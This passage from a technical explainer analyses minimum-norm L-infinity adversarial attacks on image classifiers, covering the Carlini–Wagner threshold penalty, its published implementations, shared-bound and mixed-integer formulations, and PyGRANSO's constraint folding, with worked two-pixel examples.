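The pixel limits still apply but don't affect the argument. For a fixed perturbation, each s_i appears in one term of the objective and in its own two constraints, so the best choice is the smallest value those constraints allow. That value is (|δ_i| − τ)⁺, which equals 0 if |δ_i| ≤ τ and |δ_i| − τ otherwise. Substituting it for s_i removes the slack variables and recovers the penalty that the attack minimises.

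Each unit of slack costs 1. Suppose a coordinate sits at the threshold and the attack is still failing. Pushing the coordinate outwards by a small amount h lowers c·f by about c·|∂f/∂δ_i|·h, provided the push is in the direction that helps the attack, and adds h to the slack. It pays only if

c·|∂f/∂δ_i| > 1.

At exactly 1 the two effects cancel, and the objective is indifferent.

The Lagrangian gives the same condition and shows what the multipliers are doing. Put a multiplier μ_i ≥ 0 on the limit |δ_i| ≤ τ + s_i and another, ν_i ≥ 0, on s_i ≥ 0:

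L = c·f + Σ_i s_i + Σ_i μ_i(|δ_i| − τ − s_i) − Σ_i ν_i s_i.

Setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives μ_i + ν_i = 1, so μ_i can never exceed 1. Setting the derivative with respect to δ_i to zero gives μ_i = c·|∂f/∂δ_i| for any coordinate that has moved. A multiplier can be positive only where its constraint holds with equality, which leaves three cases:

| Position of the coordinate | Multiplier μ_i |
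|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0 |
| At the threshold | between 0 and 1 |
| Above the threshold | 1 |

At the point where the attack just succeeds, f is not differentiable, so ∂f/∂δ_i stands for a subgradient there. The attack never computes these multipliers. It fixes the weight on slack at 1 and varies c, the weight on the attack loss. This is equivalent to fixing the weight on the attack loss at 1 and penalising each unit of slack by 1/c.

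A low c makes the threshold strict. The penalty on excess is a hinge, so the exactness result for hinge penalties applies. If c·|∂f/∂δ_i| stays below 1 for every coordinate, pushing any coordinate past τ raises the objective, and the minimiser is the most damaging perturbation within τ. Each round is then a fixed-budget attack with ε = τ. If the classifier is linear and no perturbation within τ succeeds, the minimiser puts every coordinate with non-zero weight at the threshold, with the same sign as its weight.

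The range of c for which this holds can be wide. On a linear classifier, minimising ‖δ‖∞ + c·f directly gives a nonzero perturbation only when c exceeds 1/‖w‖₁. The threshold penalty ignores changes up to τ, so they can lower the objective for any positive c. Changes beyond τ lower it only when c exceeds 1 divided by the largest absolute weight. If 3,072 coordinates have equal weights, this limit is 3,072 times the one for the direct penalty.

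### A threshold that is too low

At τ = 0.6 in the two-pixel example, the attack can succeed without any coordinate exceeding τ. The perturbation (0.5, 0.5) has zero attack loss and zero penalty, so for any positive c its objective value is zero, the lowest possible. The same is true of (0.6, 0.4) and every other successful perturbation whose coordinates stay within 0.6.

At τ = 0.4 no such perturbation exists. Moving both coordinates to the threshold gives w·δ = 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.76, which is 0.19 short of the margin. Closing the gap takes 0.19 units of slack in the first coordinate, which has a sensitivity of 1, or 0.19/0.9 ≈ 0.211 in the second. The objective is 0.19c at (0.4, 0.4), where the attack fails, and 0.19 at (0.59, 0.4), where it succeeds. The minimiser is therefore (0.4, 0.4) if c is below 1 and (0.59, 0.4) for any c above 1, so the attack succeeds only by exceeding the threshold.

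The table gives the minimiser for several thresholds.

| τ | c below 1 | c above 1 | Norm of the successful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | any success within τ | any success within τ | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.478 | (0.478, 0.478), fails | (0.520, 0.478) | 0.520 |
| 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4), fails | (0.59, 0.4) | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2), fails | (0.77, 0.2) | 0.77 |
| 0 | (0, 0), fails | (0.95, 0) | 0.95 |

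Once the threshold is below the true minimum of 0.5, lowering it further makes the successful result worse. The penalty depends only on the total excess over the threshold, so the attack can succeed with the smallest penalty by putting all the excess on the most sensitive coordinate. At τ = 0 the penalty is the sum of the absolute changes, and the attack changes only one pixel, as far as needed to succeed. The stopping rule in step 5 prevents this by ending the search the first time the attack has to exceed its threshold.

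The same thing can happen on an image with 3,072 coordinates, nearly equal weights and a smallest possible norm of 0.013. A threshold 10% below that norm leaves a gap, and changing the few most sensitive coordinates by almost their full range closes it with the least slack. In practice a warm start makes such an extreme result less likely, because descent starts from the last perturbation, which is already spread over the whole image, and concentrating it would reduce the objective only slightly.

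### The cost of the 0.9 schedule

Suppose the optimiser solves every round of the two-pixel attack exactly. The threshold τ takes the values 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656, 0.590, 0.531 and 0.478, and 0.531 is the smallest of these at which the attack can succeed without either coordinate exceeding τ. At 0.478, if c is still at its starting value of 0.001, it doubles ten times, to 1.024, before the reduction in the attack loss outweighs the penalty for exceeding τ. The attack then succeeds at (0.520, 0.478), but it stops because the first coordinate is above τ.

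The last threshold met is 0.531, 6% above the optimum of 0.5. In general, if τ is the last threshold met and 0.9τ is impossible, the smallest norm lies between 0.9τ and τ, so the schedule can overestimate it by up to 11% even with perfect optimisation. A factor of 0.99 would lower this maximum error to about 1%, but would take roughly ten times as many reductions.

Many of the reductions happen while τ is still far above its final value. Reducing τ from 1 to 0.16, a typical result on MNIST, takes about 17 reductions, and reaching 0.013, typical for CIFAR-10, takes about 41. At 1,000 Adam steps per reduction, the CIFAR-10 case requires about 41,000 steps, although a round can end almost immediately if its warm start already meets the new threshold.

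Within a round, the objective does not favour a smaller norm. Every successful perturbation inside the threshold scores zero and has zero gradient, so the result depends on the optimiser's path. Plain gradient descent from the original two-pixel image moves along w and first succeeds at about (0.525, 0.472), the smallest successful perturbation in the L2 norm. This perturbation stays unchanged at every threshold down to 0.531, so the attack does no better than an L2 attack until the final threshold. The successful perturbation found there has a norm of 0.520, slightly below 0.525, but Carlini and Wagner's description does not specify which of the two to return.

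Adam follows a different path because it divides each coordinate's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. If the gradient is constant, every coordinate moves by the same amount per step. Ignoring the tanh variables, Adam would go straight along the diagonal and first succeed at (0.5, 0.5), the L-infinity optimum, before the threshold had any effect. It also makes progress at c = 0.001, where plain gradient descent would barely move. A neural network's gradient changes during the attack, so Adam's advantage is smaller there, but some of the attack's quality may come from the optimiser rather than the penalty.

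### Thresholds in published code

Published versions of the attack lower τ faster than the paper's schedule. *attack_cw.py*, written for the attack library Foolbox, measures the largest change in the perturbation at the end of a successful round. It sets τ to that value if the value is smaller than τ, then multiplies τ by 0.9. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf*, uses the same rule in a version from Johns Hopkins University. If the first round finds a perturbation with a norm of 0.05, τ reaches 0.013 after about 13 reductions instead of 41. This does not affect the 11% bound, because the code still tests a threshold 10% below the best norm it has found.

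Both versions end the search when τ reaches 1/256, just below the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

The bigger departure from the paper is that both versions count a round as a success whenever the classifier gives the wrong answer, even if some coordinates exceed τ. The search can therefore continue to thresholds that are too low, where the two-pixel results get worse. *attack_cw.py* is less affected because Foolbox keeps the closest adversarial example from the whole run, whereas Villalba returns the most recent success without comparing it with earlier ones.

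With Villalba's default settings, a round also ends at the first step where the attack loss is below 0.0001. Each round starts from the last successful image plus a little random noise. If the noisy image still fools the classifier, the round ends immediately, before the penalty can shrink the perturbation. Anyone using this version to measure robustness should check the norms it returns.

The two versions also search for c differently.

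- *attack_cw.py* tries c = 0.01 first, multiplies it by 10 until the attack works, and then bisects to look for a smaller value, with five values of c in total by default. For each value of c it runs through the thresholds, so c is in the outer loop. A small c is useful here, because the attack then fails when the threshold is too low, and the failure ends the sequence.
- Villalba doubles c from 0.001 up to 2 million, as Carlini does for the L0 attack, and carries the value from one threshold to the next. By default neither of them lowers c again, so a value that one difficult round required stays in force for the rest of the search.

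Villalba also averages the excess over all n coordinates, whereas the paper sums it, so each unit of excess adds 1/n to the penalty instead of 1. For an input with 3,072 coordinates, a starting weight c of 0.001 has the same effect as a weight of about 3.1 in the original formula. This makes the thresholds much less strict, and values of c from one version do not carry over to the other.

Na and colleagues dropped both schedules and tried every combination of c and threshold from a fixed grid. For MNIST they used eight values of c, from 0.1 to 20, and thirty thresholds, from 0.02 to 0.6. Each combination ran for up to 2,000 iterations, or up to 480,000 per image. They kept a result whenever it succeeded with a smaller norm than the best so far, so trying a threshold that was too low could not worsen the final result, though it could waste time. They also divided Adam's initial learning rate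 by c, which they describe as critical. The attack took so much computation that they ran it on only 100 test images.

### Early results

Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with two sign-based methods. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by ε in a single step, in the direction given by the sign of that pixel's gradient. Iterative gradient sign, a close relative of PGD, takes many smaller steps of this kind and clips the total change to ε. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which each method worked, using a step size of 1/256 for the iterative one.

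The tests used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. The table gives the average L-infinity norm of successful perturbations. Success rates are 100% except where shown.

| Dataset and target class | Carlini–Wagner | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MNIST, random | 0.16 | 0.19 |
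| MNIST, hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random | 0.006 | 0.01 (99%) |
| ImageNet, least likely | 0.01 | 0.03 (98%) |

On small images, the Carlini–Wagner L-infinity attack found modestly smaller perturbations than iterative gradient sign. For random targets, they were about 16% smaller on MNIST and 0.001 smaller on CIFAR-10, which is about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness level. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign found smaller perturbations, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the new attacks are never worse than earlier ones. Later in the paper, Carlini and Wagner more cautiously describe the L-infinity attack as comparable in quality to prior work, with a higher success rate.

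The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were 40% smaller for random targets and about a third of the size for the least likely class. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet showed no difference between the methods, because both average perturbations were already at the smallest change that 8-bit pixels can represent. The single-step method did badly on targeted attacks, succeeding with random targets on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images.

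At this scale, rounding to whole brightness levels matters. The attack treats pixel values as real numbers and rounds them at the end, which can undo a narrow misclassification. If this happens, a greedy search changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. Carlini and Wagner report that this search never failed, and their success rates account for rounding.

Carlini and Wagner also write that their lowest-bit attack on ImageNet images can produce any desired label. Their average perturbation is about 1.5 times the size of a lowest-bit change for random targets and about 2.6 times for the least likely targets, so their results do not support this claim for every image and label.

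The result that drew the most attention concerned defensive distillation, which had reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant, here 100, then trains a second network in the same way, using the first network's output probabilities as labels. At test time the defender removes the division, which makes the second network's logits so large that the softmax saturates and gradients computed through it often round to zero.

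The L-infinity attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation. For random targets, the average perturbation norm was 0.18 on MNIST, compared with 0.16 for the undefended network, and 0.023 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.013. Carlini and Wagner call these results approximately equal to those without distillation, which is fair for MNIST, but the CIFAR-10 perturbations were 77% larger. On both datasets, the defence had mostly disrupted the attacks' gradients and left the small adversarial perturbations in place.

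The threshold penalty explains little of the L-infinity attack's success, since Carlini and Wagner's L2 and L0 attacks also succeeded every time. All three use a loss based on logits, which avoids the saturated softmax. The search over c also helps. Larger logits increase the gradient of f, so letting a coordinate exceed the threshold lowers the total objective at a much smaller c, and a search that starts from a very low value can adjust to this.

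The attack was about ten times slower than iterative gradient sign. Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact times because they had parallelised some attacks but not this one. No attack took longer than a few minutes per image.

Na and colleagues tested the threshold attack on networks trained to resist attack. On an MNIST network trained with single-step adversarial examples, iterative gradient sign at ε = 0.3 left 60.2% of test images correctly classified, while the threshold attack failed to find a perturbation within 0.3 for only 46 of its 100 images. On a network with their own added defence, the sign method left 88.9% correctly classified and the threshold attack failed on 82 of 100. The smaller gap on this second network could be chance, since the threshold attack was tested on so few images. Its grid search also used up to 480,000 gradient steps per image, compared with about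 80 for the sign method.

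## How can one shared bound replace the norm?

The threshold attack finds a good limit by trial. It lowers τ by 10%, optimises again, and stops once it has to exceed the limit to succeed. The limit can instead be an unknown of the problem. Call it the shared bound t, a single number that caps every coordinate, and let the optimiser choose it together with the perturbation:

minimise t  subject to  −t ≤ δ_i ≤ t for every i  and  f(x + δ) ≤ 0.

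Here f is the attack loss without the cut-off at zero, so it becomes negative once the attack succeeds. In the two-pixel example, f = 0.95 − δ_1 − 0.9δ_2. The pixel limits still apply, but the derivation leaves them out at first.

For a given δ, the smallest t the constraints allow is the largest |δ_i|, which is ‖δ‖∞. Minimising over t and δ together therefore gives the same answer as minimising the norm. Unlike the p-norm or log-sum-exp, this involves no approximation. This formulation replaces a function that has kinks with a linear objective and 2n linear constraints. Liang and colleagues, who take the form from earlier attack papers, describe it as decoupling the perturbation from its radius.

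### The optimality conditions

Put a multiplier α_i ≥ 0 on δ_i ≤ t, another, β_i ≥ 0, on −δ_i ≤ t, and a third, λ ≥ 0, on the attack constraint. The Lagrangian is

L = t + λ f(x + δ) + Σ_i α_i(δ_i − t) + Σ_i β_i(−δ_i − t).

At a solution, the derivative with respect to each unknown is zero. For t this gives

Σ_i (α_i + β_i) = 1,

and for δ_i it gives

λ ∂f/∂δ_i + α_i − β_i = 0.

A multiplier can be positive only where its constraint holds with equality. The classifier gets the original image right, so t is positive, and δ_i cannot equal t and −t at once. At least one of α_i and β_i is therefore zero. Write μ_i for their sum, the total multiplier on coordinate i. The second condition becomes μ_i = λ|∂f/∂δ_i|. Adding this up over all coordinates, and using the fact that the μ_i sum to 1, gives

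λ = 1/‖∇f‖₁  and  μ_i = |∂f/∂δ_i| / ‖∇f‖₁,

where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives.

Since λ is positive, f must be exactly zero, which puts the solution on the decision boundary. Every coordinate with a non-zero partial derivative has a positive μ_i, so it sits at its limit, on the side that lowers f:

δ_i = −t · sign(∂f/∂δ_i).

For a linear classifier, this is the closed form given by Hölder's inequality. For a network, the gradient on the right-hand side depends on the solution, so we can use the equation to check a candidate perturbation but not to compute one directly.

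In the two-pixel example, the gradient of f is (−1, −0.9), so ‖∇f‖₁ = 1.9. This gives λ = μ_1 = 1/1.9 ≈ 0.526 and μ_2 = 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.474. λ and μ_1 are equal only because the first weight is 1. Both coordinates are at the bound, so f = 0 becomes 0.95 − 1.9t = 0, and t = 0.5.

Each μ_i is the rate at which the smallest norm rises as the limit on coordinate i tightens. Suppose the first coordinate may reach only t − 0.1. Success then requires (t − 0.1) + 0.9t = 0.95, so t rises from 0.5 to about 0.553. The increase of 0.053 is μ_1 = 0.526 times the 0.1 reduction in the limit. Tightening the second coordinate's limit by 0.1 instead raises t by 0.047.

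Pixel limits change the calculation when a pixel reaches 0 or 1 before its change reaches t. That pixel has μ_i = 0, so its partial derivative drops out of ‖∇f‖₁. When the two pixels start at 0.7 and 0.2, the first reaches 1 after a change of 0.3, which leaves μ_2 = 1 and λ = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. Each further unit of margin then raises the smallest norm about twice as much as it did without pixel limits.

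For a network, these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They hold at any local minimum where f has a non-zero gradient, including a poor one. At a kink of f, such as where two wrong classes have the same logit, a subgradient replaces the gradient.

### Pressure on every coordinate

The multipliers 0.526 and 0.474 are also the entries of the balancing subgradient at (0.5, 0.5). Code that differentiates the norm does not return this subgradient. In the shared-bound form, each limit is a constraint with its own multiplier, and a constrained solver finds all the multipliers together.

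A shared bound t gets past the tie at (0.479, 0.479), where the line search on the norm got stuck. From that point, with t = 0.479, the problem is to find a step (d_1, d_2) and a change d_t in the bound that minimise d_t. The bounds require d_1 ≤ d_t and d_2 ≤ d_t, and the attack requires d_1 + 0.9d_2 ≥ 0.040. The solution is d_1 = d_2 = d_t = 0.021, which moves the perturbation straight to (0.5, 0.5). The step raises both coordinates together because the problem contains both bounds.

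The shared bound also removes the threshold penalty's bias towards sensitive pixels. At τ = 0.4, that penalty was lowest when the attack pushed the first coordinate alone to 0.59, which added a penalty of 0.19. Raising a shared bound t from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.1 in total, and every coordinate can use the extra room. Moving only the first coordinate to 0.59 would raise t by 0.19 and leave the extra room on the second coordinate unused.

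The benefits of rewriting the problem depend on how the solver handles the 2n constraints. A solver that penalises only the largest violation still corrects one coordinate at a time.

### Linear classifiers

When f is linear, the shared-bound problem is a linear programme because its objective and constraints are all linear. Standard solvers find its global minimum, with or without pixel limits. For a targeted attack on a linear classifier with many classes, the attack constraint becomes one linear inequality for each class other than the target. An untargeted attack requires solving one programme for each wrong class and taking the smallest result.

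Attacking a single two-class linear classifier hardly requires a solver, because the closed form gives the answer. Linear programming is more useful when the attacker has several requirements to meet. Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*, studied an attacker who wants to fool some classifiers without disturbing others that read the same input. In their motivating example, the owner of a profile photo might want to defeat a classifier that infers sexual orientation without changing a smile detector's answer.

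For the L-infinity norm, their programme minimises a single variable t subject to a_iδ_i ≤ t and −a_iδ_i ≤ t for every feature i, where δ_i is the change to the feature and a_i is the cost of changing it. It also has one linear constraint for each classifier under attack and one for each classifier to protect. They describe the approach as integer linear programming, although none of its variables has to be an integer.

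A protected classifier can change the shape of the solution. Suppose that, in the two-pixel example, a second classifier's prediction stays the same only while δ_1 − 0.5δ_2 ≤ 0.1. The old optimum, (0.5, 0.5), violates this condition because it gives 0.25. The new optimum is about (0.404, 0.607), so protecting the second classifier raises the smallest possible norm by 21%, and the two coordinates are no longer equal.

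Weighting the pixels has a similar effect. If a change to the first pixel counts twice as much as the same change to the second, the bounds are 2|δ_1| ≤ t and |δ_2| ≤ t, and the best perturbation is about (0.339, 0.679). Weights make sense when features have different units, because a change of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing for each feature.

### Small ReLU networks

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Each hidden unit outputs z = max(0, a), where a is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. If we fix which units are on (a > 0) and which are off, the whole network becomes linear. We can then find the smallest perturbation for that pattern by solving a linear programme.

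Mixed-integer programming searches over the patterns as well. It is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable b that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If a can only lie between l < 0 and u > 0, four linear constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ a,  z ≤ u·b,  z ≤ a − l(1 − b).

With b = 1, the second and fourth constraints force z = a. With b = 0, the first and third force z = 0, and the second then requires a ≤ 0. The objective is still t, and the bounds on δ are unchanged.

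A network with two hidden units shows what the exact search can find that descent misses. Let

z_1 = max(0, 1 + δ_1 + 0.9δ_2)  and  z_2 = max(0, −0.29 − 3δ_1 − 2δ_2),

and suppose the attack succeeds when z_1 + z_2 ≥ 1.95. The table gives the best perturbation for each pattern.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Best perturbation | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| on | on | (−0.4, −0.4) | 0.4 |
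| off | on | (−0.526, −0.526) | 0.526 |
| off | off | none succeeds | – |

At the original image the second unit is off, so its gradient is zero and descent depends only on the first unit. With only that unit active, the network behaves like the linear two-pixel classifier, and small enough steps lead towards (0.5, 0.5). That point satisfies every optimality condition derived above, but its norm is 25% larger than that of the true minimum, which lies in the opposite direction.

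The number of patterns doubles with each unit whose state is uncertain, so 100 such units have more than 10³⁰ patterns. Solvers rule out large groups of patterns without trying each one, but the problem still grows too fast for large networks. Liang, Mitchell and Sun (2022) write in *NCVX*, a paper on a general optimisation package, that exact mixed-integer solutions are limited to small, restricted networks and certain distances.

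An ordinary attack can make the exact problem smaller. Once descent has found a successful perturbation with norm 0.5, the search only needs to cover perturbations up to that size. Within that range, the input to the first unit stays between 0.05 and 1.95, so the unit is always on and needs no integer variable. Only the second unit, whose input can range from −2.79 to 2.21, could still be either on or off.

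### How PyGRANSO solves the problem

For deep networks, Liang and colleagues keep the shared-bound form but accept a local minimum. They use PyGRANSO, the solver in the NCVX package. It handles any objective and constraints that are differentiable almost everywhere and computes their gradients automatically, so the user supplies only the unknowns and the functions.

One iteration for the shared-bound problem works roughly as follows.

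1. Replace every constraint c_j ≤ 0 with its linear approximation at the current point. Find the step d that minimises ρ·d_t + Σ_j s_j + ½dᵀHd subject to c_j + ∇c_j·d ≤ s_j and s_j ≥ 0. Here d_t is the change in t, ρ is the weight on the objective, s_j is the slack in constraint j, and H is the BFGS estimate of curvature.
2. Check how much the step should reduce the constraint violations. If the reduction is too small next to that of a step that ignores the objective, lower ρ and solve again.
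3. Use a line search along d to choose the step length, judging each length by ρt plus the total violation.
4. Combine gradients from recent iterations, looking for a weighted combination close to zero. Stop if one exists and the constraint violations are within tolerance.

As in the Carlini–Wagner attack, each unit of slack in step 1 adds 1 to the objective, which caps every multiplier in this subproblem at 1. The solver enforces constraints more strictly by lowering ρ, which corresponds to lowering c in that attack.

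The stopping test in step 4 suits the L-infinity norm because, at the optimum, a weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) can cancel the attack loss's gradient, though neither vector can do so alone. Most attacks instead stop after a preset number of iterations, so their results don't show whether a longer run would have found a smaller perturbation.

### Folding thousands of constraints into one

For a CIFAR-10 image, the shared-bound form has 6,144 bounds involving t, 6,144 pixel limits and one attack constraint. For an Inception v3 input, there are over a million constraints in total. In every iteration, PyGRANSO solves quadratic problems with at least one multiplier per constraint, so this many constraints slow it down badly.

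Liang and colleagues reduce the number by constraint folding, which engineers have long used in design problems. A constraint c_j ≤ 0 is equivalent to max(c_j, 0) ≤ 0. The L2 norm of a list of non-negative numbers is zero only when every number is zero, so a single inequality can replace the whole list. For t ≥ 0, the folded bounds are

√( Σ_i ((|δ_i| − t)⁺)² ) ≤ 0.

The pixel limits fold in the same way, which leaves three constraints: the bounds, the pixel limits and the attack.

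The choice of the L2 norm matters. If δ = (0.5, 0.45) and t = 0.4, the coordinates exceed the bound by 0.1 and 0.05. For this example, the table gives the gradient with respect to δ of three measures of the violation.

| Measure of violation | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Largest excess | (1, 0) |
| Sum of the excesses | (1, 1) |
| L2 norm of the excesses | (0.894, 0.447) |

Combining the constraints by taking their maximum, which is common in engineering design, would restore the original constraint ‖δ‖∞ ≤ t and its sparse gradient. The L2 norm acts on every coordinate above the bound, in proportion to its excess. Squaring the L2 norm would remove its kink at zero, so the penalty would no longer be exact.

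Folding has a drawback. When a perturbation satisfies all the bounds, the folded function is zero and automatic differentiation normally returns a zero gradient, so the linear approximation in step 1 contains no information about the bounds. The solver has to exceed a bound before it gets any gradient from it, whereas separate constraints would let it step directly from (0.479, 0.479) to (0.5, 0.5). Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra kinks can make an iteration require more computation, but argue that having far fewer constraints can more than compensate.

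Their evidence consists of runs on single images. In an L2 attack on a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 0.5, folding the pixel limits substantially cut both time and iterations, and the final solution was about as good. The corresponding L-infinity runs also used a fixed budget, and only the version with folded limits finished quickly. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, left the minimum-norm problem for future work. They also enforced the pixel limits by clipping inside the network, which creates the flat spots that Carlini and Wagner warned about. The 2023 paper treats the pixel limits as a folded constraint instead.

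### Rescaling the objective

The minimum-norm problem has its own difficulty because the objective, t, is tiny compared with the folded constraint. A typical t on CIFAR-10 is around 0.03. If every coordinate exceeds its bound by 0.03, the folded violation is 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.7. PyGRANSO can lower the weight on the objective but never raise it, so it mainly reduces the violation while t barely falls.

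Liang and colleagues fix this by minimising √n·t instead of t, which multiplies the CIFAR-10 objective by about 55. They show the effect on one image, this time for the L-infinity minimum-norm problem. Without rescaling, the line search failed at around iteration 25, when t was still far above the value the rescaled run reached. They set the tolerances to 10⁻⁸ in both runs, so a loose stopping rule does not explain the difference.

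They justify the factor by the difference in scale, and the optimality conditions suggest why √n in particular works well. For the folded constraint, the smallest multiplier that enforces the bounds is the L2 norm of the μ_i. If a linear classifier is equally sensitive to every coordinate, each μ_i is 1/n and their L2 norm is 1/√n. Multiplying the objective by √n raises the multiplier to 1, the most that a slack penalty weight of 1 can enforce when ρ = 1. In the two-pixel example, the scaled multiplier is 1.001. The objective therefore gets about as much weight as it can have without overpowering the bounds. When the sensitivities are very uneven, the multiplier is larger and the solver has to lower ρ, which it can do.

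The fixed-budget problem has the opposite imbalance. Its objective, the attack's success measured in logits, can grow without limit and lead the solver away from satisfying the constraints. Liang and colleagues cap it at 0.01, because any positive value means success. On one CIFAR-10 image with an L2 budget, the capped version found a valid solution within a few iterations, while the uncapped one approached the allowed set slowly.

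### Restarts and tolerances

Random restarts are the usual protection against poor local minima, but running every restart to the end would take too long, so Liang and colleagues work in two stages. For minimum-norm attacks on CIFAR-10, they first run PyGRANSO from 10 random starting points for 50 iterations each. They pick the run with the smallest objective among those that satisfy the constraints, or the run with the smallest violation if none does. They then optimise again from that starting point for up to 4,000 iterations. This takes at most 4,500 iterations, compared with 40,000 for ten full runs. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, they use 200 iterations per start in the first stage and up to 5,000 in the second.

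This saves time only if the first few iterations predict the final result. Liang and colleagues support this with a run on a CIFAR-10 image with the L2 norm, in which the solver reached a reasonable solution early and improved it only slightly afterwards. They show no comparison with and without the two stages. The restarts can help the solver find a smaller solution. In the network with two hidden units above, for example, a random start with the second unit already on can lead to the smaller solution at (−0.4, −0.4).

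The tolerance on constraint violations for routine use is 0.01, which is loose for the L-infinity norm. A folded violation of 0.01 could mean that all 3,072 coordinates exceed t by a negligible 0.00018, or that a single coordinate exceeds t by 0.01, a third of a typical norm. The final t can therefore understate the size of the perturbation, so it is safer to measure ‖δ‖∞ directly. The same tolerance can leave the target's logit just below the largest one, so the predicted class also needs checking.

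With all the techniques in place, the L-infinity perturbations were on average about as small as those of the fast adaptive boundary attack. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the shared bound. Liang and colleagues call it "not surprising" that the shared-bound form beats minimising the norm directly, but they report no experiment comparing the two for L-infinity.

### Separate bounds for the L1 norm

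They do give such an experiment for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Here each coordinate has its own bound t_i, and the objective is the sum of the bounds:

minimise Σ_i t_i  subject to  |δ_i| ≤ t_i for every i  and  f(x + δ) ≤ 0.

Belavadi and colleagues use the same pair of forms in their linear programmes, with one t for L-infinity and a separate t_i for L1. Despite their similarity, the two forms lead to opposite kinds of perturbation, as the multipliers show.

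| | Shared t | Separate t_i |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | L-infinity | L1 |
| Multipliers on the bounds | sum to 1 over all coordinates | 1 for each coordinate |
| Multiplier on f | 1/‖∇f‖₁ | 1/max_i \|∂f/∂δ_i\| |
| Two-pixel solution | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.95, 0) |

With separate bounds, the penalty counts each coordinate's change in full, so only the coordinates with the largest partial derivative are worth changing. In the two-pixel example, the attack changes only the first pixel, as the threshold penalty also does at τ = 0. With a shared bound, all the coordinates share a single penalty, so even an insensitive one is worth moving to the limit.

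On 17 of 18 CIFAR-10 images, the form with separate bounds found a smaller L1 perturbation than direct minimisation. This is broader evidence than the single-image runs, but the argument about sparse subgradients cannot explain it, because a subgradient of the L1 norm is already dense, with an entry of 1 or −1 on every coordinate that has moved. Liang and colleagues report the improvement as an empirical finding. Moving a norm into folded constraints may therefore help PyGRANSO for some other reason too, and the L1 result would then be weak support for the sparsity explanation in the L-infinity case.

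### Fixing the bound in advance

A simpler approach is to choose the bound before the attack starts and make it impossible to exceed. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) documents such an attack in a Python library. The library calls it the Carlini & Wagner L-infinity attack, but according to the paper it differs from the original, which takes more computation and does not keep the perturbation within a given ε.

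The attack extends the tanh substitution that Carlini and Wagner used for the pixel limits. For each pixel value x_i, it combines the pixel limits and the budget into one interval, from

lo_i = max(x_i − ε, 0)  to  hi_i = min(x_i + ε, 1),

and writes the new value as

x′_i = lo_i + ½(hi_i − lo_i)(tanh(u_i) + 1).

Any value of u_i gives a pixel inside the interval. With ε = 0.1, for example, a pixel at 0.95 can move only between 0.85 and 1. The attack then minimises its loss over u by gradient descent, with a line search that doubles or halves the step. It has no norm term, no slack and no penalty weight to search for.

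This version searches for an adversarial example within a fixed budget, and nothing in its objective favours a smaller perturbation. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.6, the attack may return (0.59, 0.4) as readily as (0.5, 0.5), and with ε = 0.4 it fails. Finding the smallest norm would require repeated runs with different budgets. Halving the range from 0 to 1 after each run would narrow it to about 0.001 in ten runs, provided that each run succeeds whenever success is possible. Robustness figures from this version and from Carlini and Wagner's attack measure different things, even though the two share a name.

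The substitution also weakens the gradient near the budget. For a pixel well inside [0,1], δ_i = ε·tanh(u_i), and the derivative of δ_i with respect to u_i is

ε(1 − (δ_i/ε)²).

The slope of tanh falls to 19% of its starting value at 90% of the budget, to 2% at 99%, and to zero at the limit. The optimality conditions put every useful coordinate at its limit, so tanh is flat where the best perturbation lies. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.5, the only solution is (0.5, 0.5), which would need infinite values of u. The attack works more easily when the budget is well above the smallest successful norm.

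The problem is worse for pixels that start at 0 or 1. A pure black pixel is at the lower end of its interval, where u_i would be minus infinity. To avoid this, the library multiplies by γ = 0.999999 before applying the inverse of tanh, which makes the starting value about −7.25. The gradient there is about a million times smaller than for a mid-grey pixel with the same influence on the classifier. On MNIST, where most of each image is black, descent barely moves those pixels at first. A larger step size does not correct the imbalance, because it scales every pixel's step equally.

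The constant also makes the bound slightly inexact, because the conversion back to pixel values divides tanh(u_i) by γ, so the result can fall outside the interval by up to a millionth of ε. This error is far too small to affect a robustness measurement, but it can produce pixel values just outside [0,1]. The toolbox's developers later removed the constant from this conversion for that reason, according to a changelog on PyUp, a site that tracks Python packages.

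## How do proximal and primal-dual attacks handle the norm directly?

A shared bound gives the attack a linear objective but requires a general solver to handle thousands of constraints. Proximal attacks instead compute the best bound within each gradient step. This doesn't involve the network and takes little more than sorting the perturbation's coordinates by size. Primal-dual attacks also adjust the penalty weight c as they run, so the attacker doesn't have to restart the optimisation for each value.

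### The proximal operator of the norm

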